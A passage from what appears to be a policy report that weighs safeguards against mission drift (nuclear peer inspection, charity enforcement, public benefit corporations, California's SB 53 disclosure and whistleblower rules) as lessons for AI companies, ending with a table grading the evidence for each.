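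The contract protected the directors' seats but left the owner in charge of the chief executive and most of the money, and the owner used the bylaws to get around this protection. Twenty quiet years were weak evidence of the protection's strength, because the board's demands had rarely cost Unilever much. It is less clear whether the mission itself has drifted. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the company still campaigns for refugees and that its sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026. Cohen's test is whether the company will still take stands that "not everybody agrees with", and it is hard to see who could now make it do so against Magnum's wishes.

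### Peers and insurers

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities feared that one more accident would turn the public against all their reactors. In December 1979 they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains why peer pressure worked among nuclear utilities. A careless utility endangered everyone's business, so its peers had a reason to press it to improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) revealed the grades at a closed annual meeting of chief executives, where those running poor plants had to face the peers whose businesses they were endangering. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share what they knew about operating reactors without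 helping a competitor.

Utilities also faced financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's findings when it sets premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also made every reactor owner contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's private insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million for each reactor.

But INPO criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors that the company's management had still not changed enough, and its two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the backing of a powerful regulator.

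Automatic shutdowns caused by faults fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was also demanding better training, and every utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group. Better maintenance also kept reactors running and earning money, so peer pressure partly pushed utilities toward something profitable.

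Shared danger alone does not make an industry regulate itself well. The chemical companies in Responsible Care also shared a reputation, but without inspections or sanctions comparable to those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), they lagged behind the rest of their industry. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the presidential commission recommended a safety institute modeled on INPO and independent of lobbying, but the oil industry put its institute inside its main lobbying group.

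INPO is also secretive. An antinuclear group sued for some of its reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors have grown lenient. AI companies would find INPO's model harder to copy because, unlike the utilities, they compete for the same customers.

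### Who can sue

A state attorney general is usually the main enforcer of a charity's purpose. A survey published in 2016 by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time state staff overseeing charities. The United States has more than a million charities, or about 3,000 per staff member, so most can expect little scrutiny unless someone complains.

Outside enforcement can be effective when it happens. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped keep OpenAI under nonprofit control in 2025, and fewer hospitals became for-profit in states where officials could veto the change. But an attorney general may put local interests ahead of a charity's purpose. In 2002 a charitable trust that supports a school for needy children tried to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed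 the sale because it might hurt the local community. A court temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees abandoned it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated from Hershey's share price that blocking the sale left in place about $850 million of waste at the expense of the children's trust.

Lawsuits over a public benefit corporation's purpose are even rarer. Delaware created the form in 2013, and its Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of such a corporation's directors on 29 July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). That case, over the student lender MPower, was about whether directors had to get stockholders the best price, and nobody asked the court to make the company serve students better.

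According to Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression*, the legal protection for informed, disinterested directors also defeated a claim that the investors who gained control had helped the directors breach their duties.

The lack of lawsuits may be due to stockholders' incentives, and doesn't necessarily mean that companies are keeping their promises. Suppose a stockholder with 2% of a company spends $1 million on a lawsuit to stop it from earning $100 million by abandoning its mission. If she wins, she loses the $1 million and her $2 million share of the profit, so she would sue only if she cared a great deal about the mission.

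### Disclosure and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain significant changes to the framework within 30 days and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity would probably hurt a large company more than the fine.

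The law makes companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but companies still write them, so they have a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. In the law's second month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although it gave other reasons.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model, so the early dispute depended on the framework's wording. California based the claims it announced against OpenAI in November on much older law than SB 53. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 2027, so it is too early to say whether SB 53 has changed anyone's conduct.

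Putting safety records in front of investors seems to have made US mines safer. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the US financial regulator have had to include these records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at these companies' mines fell by 13% relative to other mines, and safety citations by 11%, while workers' productivity fell by about 1%. AI companies, however, have too few catastrophes to provide a comparable safety record.

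SB 53's protections for safety staff include an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. These protections address much of the substance of the demands in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of the law.

Legal protection may also be too weak to bring whistleblowers forward without a reward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. A researcher with millions of dollars in AI shares also has more to lose than most employees. SB 53 can require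 a company to pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees but offers no reward.

Companies can also publish safety reviews without a law requiring it, and METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that such reviews can be candid. Brady notes that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. That is a real setback in a close race. But Anthropic's chief executive said that no incident had prompted the delay, and outsiders cannot tell whether the published reviews influenced it.

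### How strong the evidence is

The table grades each safeguard by the evidence that it slowed drift or improved conduct. "Strong" means researchers ran an experiment, and "moderate" means they compared similar groups with and without the safeguard. "Weak" means the evidence comes from single cases, or from periods when much else changed. None of the strong or moderate evidence comes from AI companies.

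| Safeguard | Best evidence | How it failed or could fail | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers that companies neither choose nor pay directly | Fewer false passes and less pollution in Gujarat | Industry could influence whoever runs the fund | Strong |
| Official veto over a change of legal form | Fewer hospitals became for-profit | Officials may pursue other aims, as at Hershey | Moderate |
| Compulsory safety disclosure | Fewer injuries at American mines | Companies may promise less or use vaguer words | Moderate |
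| Rewards for whistleblowers | Employees exposed more fraud in health care | May not cover dangers that break no law | Moderate |
| Foundation ownership | Danish companies survived longer | Preserves the company, whatever it does | Moderate for survival, weak for purpose |
| Separating regulator from promoter | Japan's new regulator refused to let a reactor restart | Presidents and ministries regained influence | Weak |
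| Inspection by peers, with insurers and a regulator behind it | Far fewer automatic reactor shutdowns after 1980 | Secrecy, or a weak regulator | Weak |
| Published safety reviews | METR's criticism of Anthropic | Companies can ignore reviews or rewrite their policies | Weak |
| Independent board guaranteed by contract | Two decades at Ben & Jerry's | Owner changed the bylaws, and directors could not sue for the company | Weak |
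| Whistleblower protection without rewards | No clear results yet from SB 53 | Staff may have too much to lose | None yet |
| Investors' lawsuits over a public benefit | No known success in Delaware | Those who sue bear the cost and gain little | None yet |
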